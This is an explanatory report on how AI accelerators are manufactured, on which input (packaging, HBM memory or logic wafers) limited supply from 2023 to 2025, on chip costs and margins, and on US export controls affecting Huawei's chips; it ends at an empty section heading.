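# AI accelerator manufacturing capacity and when cheap chips will reach buyers outside the leading firms

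## How an AI accelerator is made and what limits output

An AI accelerator is a packaged processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's B300 or Huawei's Ascend 950. Since 2023, buyers have wanted more accelerators than the industry could make. The leading firms have first claim on the supply. They are a fairly small, mostly American group of chip designers, cloud companies, AI laboratories and the manufacturers that serve them. The open question is which other buyers can get accelerators, when and at what price.

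One popular answer is that Chinese manufacturers will soon make accelerators cheap. Whether that is plausible depends mostly on what happens inside factories, so it helps to begin by following a single chip through them. ("Chip" here means the finished package. A single piece of silicon inside it is a die.)

### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators but have other companies manufacture them. Their engineers use specialised design software that also checks whether a factory's process can make the chip, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*. The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The leading firms nearly always use TSMC of Taiwan. Analysts often put TSMC's share of the world's advanced logic capacity at about 90%, according to the *Methodology* for the research group Epoch AI's estimates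 of chip components.

Production begins with a wafer, a bare disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Factories, or fabs, measure their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin processing. Over the following weeks, the fab builds transistors and then the wiring between them, one patterned layer at a time. To pattern a layer, a lithography machine projects light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch or fill the resulting shapes.

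The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, so they can print much finer features in one exposure. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. A fab with only DUV machines can still make fairly dense circuits by multipatterning, or splitting the pattern for one layer into several coarser patterns and printing them in turn. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so output falls and cost rises. In a study of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI puts the density of the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process reaches about 224 million.

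Workers next test the dies with probes while they are still on the wafer, then saw the wafer apart. A lithography machine can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a die, so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B300, has two dies per package.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in other factories. A logic die can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and conventional memory on a circuit board connects through too few wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through the memory wafers, fills them with copper, thins the wafers to tens of microns and bonds eight, twelve or more dies together. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each layer had a 99% chance of being bonded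 correctly, an eight-layer stack would work 92% of the time and a twelve-layer stack 89%.

Packaging connects logic and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with thousands of short, dense copper connections that carry data between them. TSMC processes several of these packages on each 300 mm wafer, so the industry also counts packaging capacity in wafers. A failure at this stage is expensive because it scraps both logic dies and memory that had already passed their own tests. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of packages work in the older version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer in the more complicated version that Blackwell needs.

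The same source gives rough times for each step:

| Step | Who does it for the leading firms | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer fabrication | TSMC | 8–14 weeks |
| Wafer testing and dicing | TSMC and test contractors | 1–4 weeks |
| HBM production, in parallel | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 8–16 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | Chiefly TSMC | 6–10 weeks |
| Final assembly and test | TSMC and outside contractors | About 8 weeks, including packaging |

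The steps in the logic route add up to about 17 to 26 weeks. Epoch AI's Huawei study allows a similar time, five months, from starting a memory wafer to having a finished chip. All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's central lag for logic is ten weeks in its methodology and twelve in its *FAQ*. The methodology also labels the lag "logic die fabrication" but counts it from the completed wafer to the sale of the finished chip, so the first row of the table may include time outside the fab.

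Manufacturers call the time an item takes from start to finish its cycle time, and the engineering website EmbeddedRelated uses the term for wafers. A line with a five-month cycle time can still deliver a million chips a month if enough wafers enter it, so a long cycle time does not in itself make chips scarce. But a decision to make more chips takes about five months to increase deliveries, even in a fab with idle machines.

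### Output as a minimum

A fab with a mountain of logic dies and no memory ships nothing. Every package needs all of its parts, so the number of finished chips cannot exceed what the scarcest input allows:

finished chips = packaging yield × min(logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging slots)

"Logic dies" and "HBM stacks" here mean those that have passed their tests, and a packaging slot is room on the line for one attempt at a package. The packaging yield, the share of attempts that succeed, multiplies the whole expression because a failed attempt uses up the slot, the dies and the memory. Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse, dividing the number of chips sold by the yields to work out how many wafers and how much memory they consumed.

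In this example, an accelerator is laid out like Blackwell, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and 95% of packages work. The monthly supplies in this table are invented, and the numbers in brackets show how many packages each supply could fill.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Packaging slots | Finished chips | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 240,000 (120,000) | 800,000 (100,000) | 80,000 | 76,000 | Packaging |
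| Packaging doubles | 240,000 (120,000) | 800,000 (100,000) | 160,000 | 95,000 | Memory |
| Memory also rises by half | 240,000 (120,000) | 1,200,000 (150,000) | 160,000 | 114,000 | Logic dies |

Doubling packaging capacity yields only 25% more chips, because there is only enough memory for 100,000 packages. Increasing the memory supply by 50% then adds only 20%, because there are only enough logic dies for 120,000. Scaling output in proportion to packaging capacity would give a forecast of 152,000 chips after packaging doubled, which is 60% too high. Something like this first change happened between 2023 and 2025, when the shortage moved from packaging to memory.

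Which input limits output depends on the chip's design as well as on the factories. Suppose that after packaging capacity doubles, the designer cuts the memory from eight stacks to six. The same 800,000 stacks are now enough for 133,000 packages, so logic becomes the limit, and output reaches 114,000 without a new memory plant, though each chip is weaker. Two accelerators can therefore need very different amounts of the three inputs, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives this as the reason for tracking each input separately instead of relying on chip counts.

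Stockpiled parts also let a company temporarily produce more than its current suppliers could support, until the stockpile runs out. In the first row of the table, a third of the logic dies go into storage every month. Stockpiles matter for the leading firms (Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, according to Epoch AI) and much more for China's chipmakers.

### Yield and die size

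How many working logic dies a foundry gets depends on its wafer starts and on how many dies on each wafer survive. Dust and small process errors leave defects scattered across the silicon. In the simplest model, a single defect anywhere on a die kills it. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average, falling at random, a die of area A has A × D of them on average, and the probability that it has none is

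yield = exp(−A × D)

In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a die area of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². If D is the number of defects per square centimetre, then 1.37 × D = −ln(0.70) = 0.357, so D is about 0.26. An 800 mm² die, about the size of a large accelerator's, has nearly six times the area, and at the same defect density its yield is exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%.

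A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm². Ignoring waste at the round edge, it holds 88 dies of 800 mm², and at a 12% yield about 11 of them work. The same wafer holds 176 dies of 400 mm², and at a 35% yield about 62 work. That is enough for 31 two-die packages, compared with 11 single-die packages containing the same area of silicon. This is presumably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950. Smaller dies ease a shortage of logic but require more packaging work, because each package has more pieces to place and connect.

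The formula underestimates real yields. Defects tend to cluster, so they ruin fewer dies than if they were scattered randomly, and designers include spare units so that a slightly faulty die can still be sold with part of it switched off. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced process nodes at 50 to 85%, with lower yields for larger dies. For an 800 mm² die, a 50% yield corresponds to about 0.09 defects per square centimetre, a third of the density in the Kirin example. The 12% figure therefore illustrates how sharply yield falls as dies get larger, and is not an estimate of SMIC's actual yield on accelerators.

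Reducing defects helps large dies most. If the defect density in the example halves to 0.13, yield rises from 70% to 84% for the small die and from 12% to 35% for the 800 mm² die. A fab could almost triple its output of working large dies this way without buying more machines. But it first has to find the sources of the defects, which it does largely by making wafers.

### Why new capacity takes years

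Suppliers are building more factories, as one would expect if accelerators are scarce and profitable, but new factories are slow to add output. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production.

New investment therefore takes years to add much output. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion over the year. Wei told investors that this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that he was looking to 2028 and 2029 for the gap between demand and supply to narrow (TSMC, 2026). At TSMC's second fab in Arizona, for example, the building was already complete that January, but the company still had to install the machines and expected volume production in the second half of 2027,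 at least a year and a half after the building was finished.

Chipmaking machines are hard to get. In October, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that equipment supply was tight and that the company plans capacity with toolmakers well in advance (Chinese transcript in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The toolmakers' own capacity is also limited. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028.

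TSMC (2026) estimated that a wholly new generation of technology takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production. In January, Wei estimated that a chip designer needs two or three years to make full use of an advanced process, then another one or two to bring the approved product up to volume. A company that cannot get enough wafers from TSMC therefore cannot quickly switch to Samsung or Intel.

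To increase output faster, TSMC has been converting machines from its 5 nm process to 3 nm, shifting work between process nodes, and getting more wafers out of existing lines. These measures help, but converting machines reduces 5 nm capacity, which several accelerators still need.

The supplier's fear of building too much also limits output. A leading-edge fab is very expensive. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei thought would pay for four or more plants. The owner has to commit the money years before learning what demand will be, and most of the cost remains even if the machines stand idle. Asked in January whether demand for AI was real, Wei said that he was "very nervous" about it too and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". TSMC does not simply add up what customers ask for. Wei said in July that he believed each of them, but that "all the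 truth together is not a truth". His worry is sensible, since several customers can each plan in good faith to win the same business. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

A less charitable reading of this caution is that TSMC loses little by being slightly short of capacity, because full factories are profitable. Huang said in January that high utilisation, helped by "our disciplined approach to capacity planning", supported the company's margins. But a JPMorgan analyst suggested in July that a market leader should not want undersupply to last very long. Customers who cannot get wafers have a reason to invest in rivals, even if those rivals take years to become useful.

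By October TSMC seemed to be giving more weight to the second consideration. It had raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion and had nearly 20 plants under construction, and Wei said that it did not want to leave business to others. Its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, a Korean report on the same call. According to 张, TSMC is adding another 3 nm fab at its existing site in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. That is faster than Wei's rule of thumb, so either building next to working fabs takes less time or preparations had begun before the announcement.

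### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because chips differ in speed, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, based on an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed in eight-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The rating is for "dense" arithmetic, meaning that it gives no credit for skipping zeros. For chips without native eight-bit arithmetic, such as Huawei's older Ascend 910C, Epoch AI compares sixteen-bit speeds. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is rated at about 1,000 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of them equal roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents.

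Rated arithmetic speed is the most a chip can reach, and how close it gets depends on factors the unit leaves out, such as memory bandwidth. The 950DT moves data to and from its memory about as fast as an H100 does. When a model generates an answer piece by piece, the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. On such work, a 950DT might do nearly as much as an H100, twice its value in the unit.

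Networking matters because large models run on many chips at once. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but traffic leaving the rack drops to 100 gigabytes a second. A job that runs across several racks can therefore leave arithmetic units idle while they wait for data, and a count of H100-equivalents doesn't reflect that lost time.

Software can make a larger difference than either. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis on one type of Nvidia rack, which produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further below their ratings. Because errors can be this large, a 20% difference between two totals in H100-equivalents means very little, though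 a twentyfold difference would remain after correcting for any one of them.

### Other makers and other buyers

"Outside the leading firms" can mean two things, and arguments about cheap chips often slide between them.

Other makers are companies trying to produce accelerators without the leading firms' factories and tools. Huawei, the main example, gets its logic dies from SMIC and part of its memory from the Chinese company CXMT. Such a company needs enough working dies, fast memory and packaging, but has no EUV machines and limited access to foreign HBM. Its delay is the time its own factories take to match a given chip or production volume after a leading firm achieves it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022, which makes the delay in performance about four years.

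Other buyers are universities, smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses and most of the world's governments. They do not need a fab, so their delay is the time until someone sells them chips, or time on chips, at a price they can afford. Such a buyer might get a current Nvidia chip in the year of its release by paying enough, but might wait many years to get the same computing power at a tenth of the price.

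New chipmakers can make progress without helping buyers outside the leading firms. If Chinese cloud companies take everything Huawei can produce, a university in Brazil has no more chips to choose from than before. These buyers could also gain without any new maker, if TSMC's new plants caught up with demand or the leading firms sold their older machines.

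## 2023 to 2025: the shortage moves from packaging to memory

After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, demand for accelerators grew beyond what Nvidia could supply. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reported that by July 2023 Nvidia had sold out of H100s until early 2024, even though it was raising output to more than 400,000 a quarter. OpenAI was holding back models because it lacked the chips to run them. Some of the demand was speculative, coming from start-ups with no proven business and from some big technology firms that feared falling behind.

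TSMC could easily have made more logic dies. Phone and PC makers were cutting their orders, and TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year. Patel and colleagues put the utilisation of its 5 nm lines, which also make the H100's die, below 70%. Nvidia ordered wafers well before they could be packaged, and TSMC stored them almost finished. This arrangement kept TSMC's machines busy and got Nvidia a slightly better price. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei said that the company had no trouble supplying wafers for AI but could not fully meet demand for CoWoS.

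### Why CoWoS ran out

Before the AI boom, CoWoS was a small, specialised business. Xilinx, which makes reprogrammable chips, was one of its first customers, and some designers of networking and supercomputer chips also used it. The H100 needs CoWoS because its 814 mm² logic die shares an interposer with five HBM stacks. Ordinary phone and PC processors do not use CoWoS, so the slump freed capacity on TSMC's wafer lines but not in CoWoS packaging. Patel and colleagues thought AI customers had used up all the spare CoWoS and HBM capacity by the end of March 2023.

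Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the cause was "the shortage of our CoWoS capacity" (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). He said TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs and would take a year and a half to catch up. He attributed the shortage to a sudden tripling of demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

Other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, offered similar methods but were slow to expand. According to the analysts Shilov cites, this was because the packager earns a thin margin on each package but stands to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of dies and memory when one fails. Nvidia did start placing orders with Amkor and UMC, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023).

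The same article put TSMC's capacity in mid-2023 at about 8,000 wafers a month, with a reported target of 14,500 to 16,600 by the end of 2024. TechPowerUp (2023) reported a forecast of 12,000 for the end of 2023. TSMC soon planned larger increases. In July 2023 it promised to double capacity in 2024. AnandTech's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026* reported a plan to more than quadruple the 2023 level, and by October 2024 the company was talking about doubling capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to TechSpot.

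TSMC does not publish its actual CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' reports. These imply a capacity of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew almost fivefold in two years.

That is much faster than TSMC can add leading-edge fabs. One reason is that TSMC already had the building. According to Patel and colleagues, the packaging plant it opened at Zhunan, Taiwan, in June 2023 was larger than all its other packaging plants combined and still had plenty of room for more machines. TSMC could also reuse some machines from a simpler packaging process for phone chips, which had spare capacity. Packaging also takes a much smaller share of TSMC's investment. The company set aside 70 to 80% of its 2026 capital budget for advanced process technologies,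 and only 10 to 20% for packaging, testing and mask-making together (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

Wafer counts overstate the growth in finished chips, because packages were getting bigger. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says that the older type of CoWoS interposer grew over about a decade from the area of one lithography exposure to 3.3 times that area. TSMC was developing a version 5.5 times that area. A 300 mm wafer has room for 25 interposers of the 3.3-exposure size but only 15 of the 5.5-exposure size, ignoring waste at the edge.

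Even so, TSMC had badly underestimated the market. In July 2023 it forecast that AI processors would grow from about 6% of its revenue to a low-teens percentage within five years, but accelerators already made up a high-teens percentage in 2025. TSMC's definition of the category may have changed, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

### Working back from chips to parts

It is hard to say when packaging stopped being the binding constraint, because companies do not disclose how much of each input they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) presents quarterly estimates of this use in 2024 and 2025 for the four leading American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon).

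Epoch AI first estimates, largely from revenue, how many chips of each model the four companies sold, and adds those they had made but not sold. New export rules in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a model for the Chinese market, and at the end of the year it reportedly also held about 700,000 H200s.

A chip sold in April probably went through packaging in February, so Epoch AI then assigns two-thirds of the memory and packaging used in a quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter. For logic wafers, it assigns about 77%.

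It then converts the chips into parts. For memory the formula is

spending on HBM = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Making a million B300s with 288 gigabytes each would require $4.8 billion of memory, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte and a packaging yield of 90%. The price is Epoch AI's central estimate for the B200, and the yield is a round number within Epoch's range for that chip. Similar formulas give the numbers of logic wafers and CoWoS wafers.

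Finally, Epoch AI divides each total by its estimate of world supply. For logic, it estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing the revenue from each process node by an assumed price per wafer, then adds the few wafers made elsewhere. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 including those made elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, for which Patel and colleagues write, put TSMC's shipments at about 385,000. For CoWoS, Epoch AI assumes that capacity changed at a steady rate between the year-end figures. It measures HBM supply in dollars, estimating the whole market from the revenues and market shares of SK Hynix and Micron. It checks the result against Micron's figures for the whole market, which are $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

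Nearly every step in this calculation is an estimate. Epoch AI runs it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports 90% intervals. It trusts the annual totals more than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when each company built up its stocks. The estimates for two quarters of 2025 are especially uncertain. In many runs, the four designers use more CoWoS in the first quarter than existed, and the fourth-quarter figure includes some memory that Nvidia may not have used until January 2026. The model also leaves out stocks of unfinished chips and parts for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their consumption.

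Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of the world's HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI puts it at 69%. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates 187,000. This agreement is reassuring, but the check is not entirely independent because TrendForce is also a source for the model's CoWoS capacity figures.

### How the limit moved

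The table shows the four designers' estimated share of world supply.

| Quarter | CoWoS | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The change came for CoWoS in the second quarter of 2025, when the share fell to 83%. Liu had predicted in September 2023 that the shortage would last a year and a half, which was about right.

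TSMC's managers were more reluctant to say that packaging had eased. In July, on the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked whether CoWoS supply would come into balance in 2026. Wei said he did not want to use that word and that TSMC was trying to "narrow the gap". In October, on the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), he said that both wafer and packaging capacity were "very tight".

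The two accounts can be reconciled. The 84% share excludes customers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft, so the other 16% of capacity was not necessarily idle. The easing was also uneven. By mid-2025, according to reports that Epoch AI cites, stocks were building up in the older version of CoWoS, while supply of the newer version used for Blackwell stayed tight. Packaging had probably stopped limiting total output by then, but a designer who needed more of the newer version would have seen little improvement.

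In a separate Epoch AI estimate for 2025, the same four companies used over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM, while the explorer's annual figure for CoWoS is 87%. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of months. The explorer divides the year's consumption, about 560,000 wafers, by capacity in calendar 2025, about 645,000 wafers. The separate estimate measures capacity over a period starting about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had fewer machines and could supply only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The same consumption would be 90 to 97% of that supply. The two calculations also treat inventory differently, so the choice of months does not explain the whole difference.

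The estimates for logic in 2025 vary from 10 to 12% for the same reason. Ten per cent of the 3.8 million advanced wafers in calendar 2025 is 380,000, which is 11 to 12% of the 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers in the separate estimate's earlier period. The estimates for HBM differ little, since the explorer's annual figure is already about 90%.

### Why memory tightened

SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025, which is better evidence of a shortage than a 97% share of HBM. The share alone does not prove a shortage, because almost all HBM goes into accelerators and the biggest accelerator designers would buy most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI also measures supply by the value of the memory that manufacturers sold, which leaves out any they could not sell.

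Memory per chip was rising quickly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, an H200 has 141, a B200 has 192 and a B300 has 288. At the same price and packaging yield as in the earlier example, a million H200s need $2.35 billion of memory, while a million B300s need $4.8 billion, which is over 40% of the world's HBM sales in the fourth quarter of 2025. By then, B300s made up 63% of the units in Epoch AI's sales estimates. Google's TPU v7 also has much more memory than the chip it replaced.

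Memory per unit of computing power did not rise in the same way. A B300 has more memory than an H200, but it also has more than twice the rated arithmetic speed, so the ratio of memory to speed is roughly the same. The four designers needed more HBM because they were building far more computing power.

Only three companies could supply that memory. In 2023, SK Hynix had more than 95% of the market for HBM3, the generation used in most H100s, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung was due to start shipping HBM3 later that year. Micron was still struggling to make the best version of an older generation, and Patel and colleagues did not believe its promise to ship a newer one in early 2024. But Micron's HBM revenue passed $1 billion a quarter in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and was nearly $2 billion two quarters later. Micron, already a large memory company with its own factories and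 customers, therefore needed about two years to become a serious HBM supplier.

Existing memory plants could not easily make up the difference. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A manufacturer that converts a line to HBM therefore gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for every gigabyte of HBM it gains. Making more of both requires new cleanrooms, which take years to build.

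HBM output grew during this period. Epoch AI estimates that the world market rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 4.5 times. The four designers' spending on HBM increased more, by about 6.6 times, because their share of the market rose from about two-thirds to nearly all. Part of the share they gained had belonged to Chinese buyers, who stockpiled HBM before American export controls cut off most of their supply at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 other buyers had almost no share left to lose, so the four could increase their purchases only as fast as manufacturers could increase output.

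Nvidia gained most from this. Its HBM purchases almost tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, and its share of the HBM market rose from 46% to 69%. Epoch AI partly links this to Nvidia's policy of ordering parts with long lead times well in advance. A chip designer with less money to commit early would have found HBM much harder to get.

### What the parts cost

Spending on parts by the four designers, in billions of dollars, shows the same shift:

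| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Memory accounts for about $19 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13 to 14%. Uncertainty in the cost of memory alone gives ranges of 48 to 56% at the start and 60 to 67% at the end. The ranges would overlap only if the errors in every component's cost fell in the least favourable directions at once, so the rise is probably real.

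These totals cover the boards and power parts attached to each accelerator, but not servers, networking equipment, cooling or buildings. A buyer who wants working computing power has to pay for those too.

### Why logic was a softer limit

Wei said in July 2025 that TSMC's 5 nm capacity was very tight and its 3 nm capacity even tighter. Epoch AI nevertheless calls logic a "softer constraint", because accelerators used only about a tenth of advanced logic capacity. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. To double their use of logic wafers, the four would have needed about 11% of the wafers that other customers were buying. They could not have doubled their use of HBM in the same way, because other customers were not buying enough of it.

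The four could also afford to outbid phone and PC makers. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts logic at less than 15% of the chip's production cost. If TSMC had doubled its wafer price, a B200 would have cost Nvidia less than $960 more to make, about 3% of a $32,000 selling price. Few phone makers could absorb a doubling in the price of their main processor so easily.

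However, TSMC does not simply sell its wafers to the highest bidder. In January 2026 Huang called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and Wei said that customers now begin working with the company at least two to three years ahead. A designer with plenty of money but no early commitment might still have had to wait. But TSMC could shift capacity between process nodes fairly easily, because its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes share about 85 to 90% of their tools, as Wei said in July 2025.

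The estimate of a tenth may be too low. A high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025 is $21 billion to $23 billion, but the four designers' spending on logic and CoWoS in the table totals only $15 billion. Packaging does not seem to explain the gap. Culpium's *TSMC Earnings Show AI Is Lifting All Boats* reported that advanced packaging would bring in about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or roughly $12 billion. CoWoS is most of that, which fits Epoch AI's estimate fairly well. Some of the missing $6 billion to $8 billion must have come from accelerator designers outside the study. But even if the four designers had spent all of it on logic wafers, their share of TSMC's 3 and 5 nm revenue would have been between a fifth and a quarter, leaving most of the wafers to other customers.

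This cushion depended on accelerators being a small part of the market. The more of TSMC's advanced capacity accelerators use, the fewer wafers their designers can buy away from other customers. In 2026, most of the main accelerator families were moving to 3 nm.

### How much of the price is margin

Production cost is a small part of what a buyer pays for an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to produce, including $2,900 for memory and $1,100 for packaging. Most of the rest goes to logic, boards, power parts, and the dies and memory lost when packaging fails. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a Blackwell chip would sell for between $30,000 and $40,000, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. At those prices, production cost is 16 to 21% of the sale price, which leaves a gross margin of 79 to 84%.

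Other estimates are similar. The investment firm Raymond James, quoted by TechRadar, estimated that a B200 costs over $6,000 to produce and an H100 costs $3,320. H100s reportedly sold for $25,000 to $40,000 at the height of demand, which would be a margin of 87 to 92%. SemiAnalysis put the margin above 85%.

Nvidia has to pay for research, software and sales out of this, and Epoch AI points out that most Blackwell chips are sold inside larger systems, which probably earn lower margins. But the $6,400 includes suppliers' profits. TSMC's gross margin across its whole business was about 60% in 2025, so the cost of running the factories is lower still.

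Halving the manufacturing cost of a B200 would have lowered its $32,000 price by only $3,200, even if Nvidia had passed on the whole saving. If Nvidia had instead accepted a gross margin of 50%, the price would have fallen to $12,800 with no change in the factories. It had little reason to do so while memory limited how many chips it could make and customers bought nearly all it was allowed to sell them. A lower price would have changed who got the chips without increasing the supply.

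## 2022 to 2025: Chinese accelerators built with foreign dies and memory

Huawei could afford parts for advanced accelerators, but American law kept most suppliers from selling to it. The US government put the company on a trade restriction list in 2019, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and from October 2022 it restricted sales to China as a whole. Huawei still shipped about 1.3 million accelerators in 2024 and 2025, according to one widely used estimate, and many of them contained logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

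### What the United States restricted

The first rule to cover all of China was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau began requiring a licence to send high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China, and would refuse most applications by default. It also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Nearly every fab has some American tools, so the rule covered chips from Taiwan too.

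A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the test for a controlled chip. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get around the rule. The new test uses total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), or about 19 per square millimetre of die. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, one of the lower controlled categories starts at a score of 1,600 for chips that also score at least 3.2 per square millimetre.

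The test does not measure memory, so Nvidia could sell China the H20, which has more memory than an H100 but much less arithmetic speed (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). New rules interrupted those sales in April 2025. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had access to Blackwell chips through Oracle and Google.

The 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking tools. Those restrictions took effect on 7 October, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule, and the ones on chips followed two weeks later. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of machine. In December 2024 the bureau also claimed authority over some machines made abroad with American technology, or containing chips made with it, but exempted shipments from certain allied countries. Japan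 and the Netherlands often follow American tool controls six months late or never, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. ASML could still sell some SMIC sites a DUV machine capable of making 7 nm-class chips.

A Chinese designer can have its chips made by a foreign foundry instead of a Chinese one, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted foundry services too. Since 2022, a company headquartered in China has needed an American licence to send abroad the technology for producing a controlled chip, if it developed that technology with certain American software. The bureau advised recipients abroad to consider confirming that the sender had a licence, but that check works only if the foundry knows what it is making and for whom.

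The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted HBM last. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required a licence for memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a limit that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The rule is broader than Patel and colleagues describe. They say it covers only memory more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation that Huawei uses.

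The same rule made it harder for China to produce its own HBM. The bureau had defined advanced memory by feature size, which let factories make denser memory, including HBM, without meeting the definition. It switched to a definition based on density and memory cell size to extend the restrictions on supplying advanced fabs to factories making HBM. But by September 2025, the US had still not put CXMT, China's main maker of this type of memory, on its restriction list.

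### The dies from TSMC

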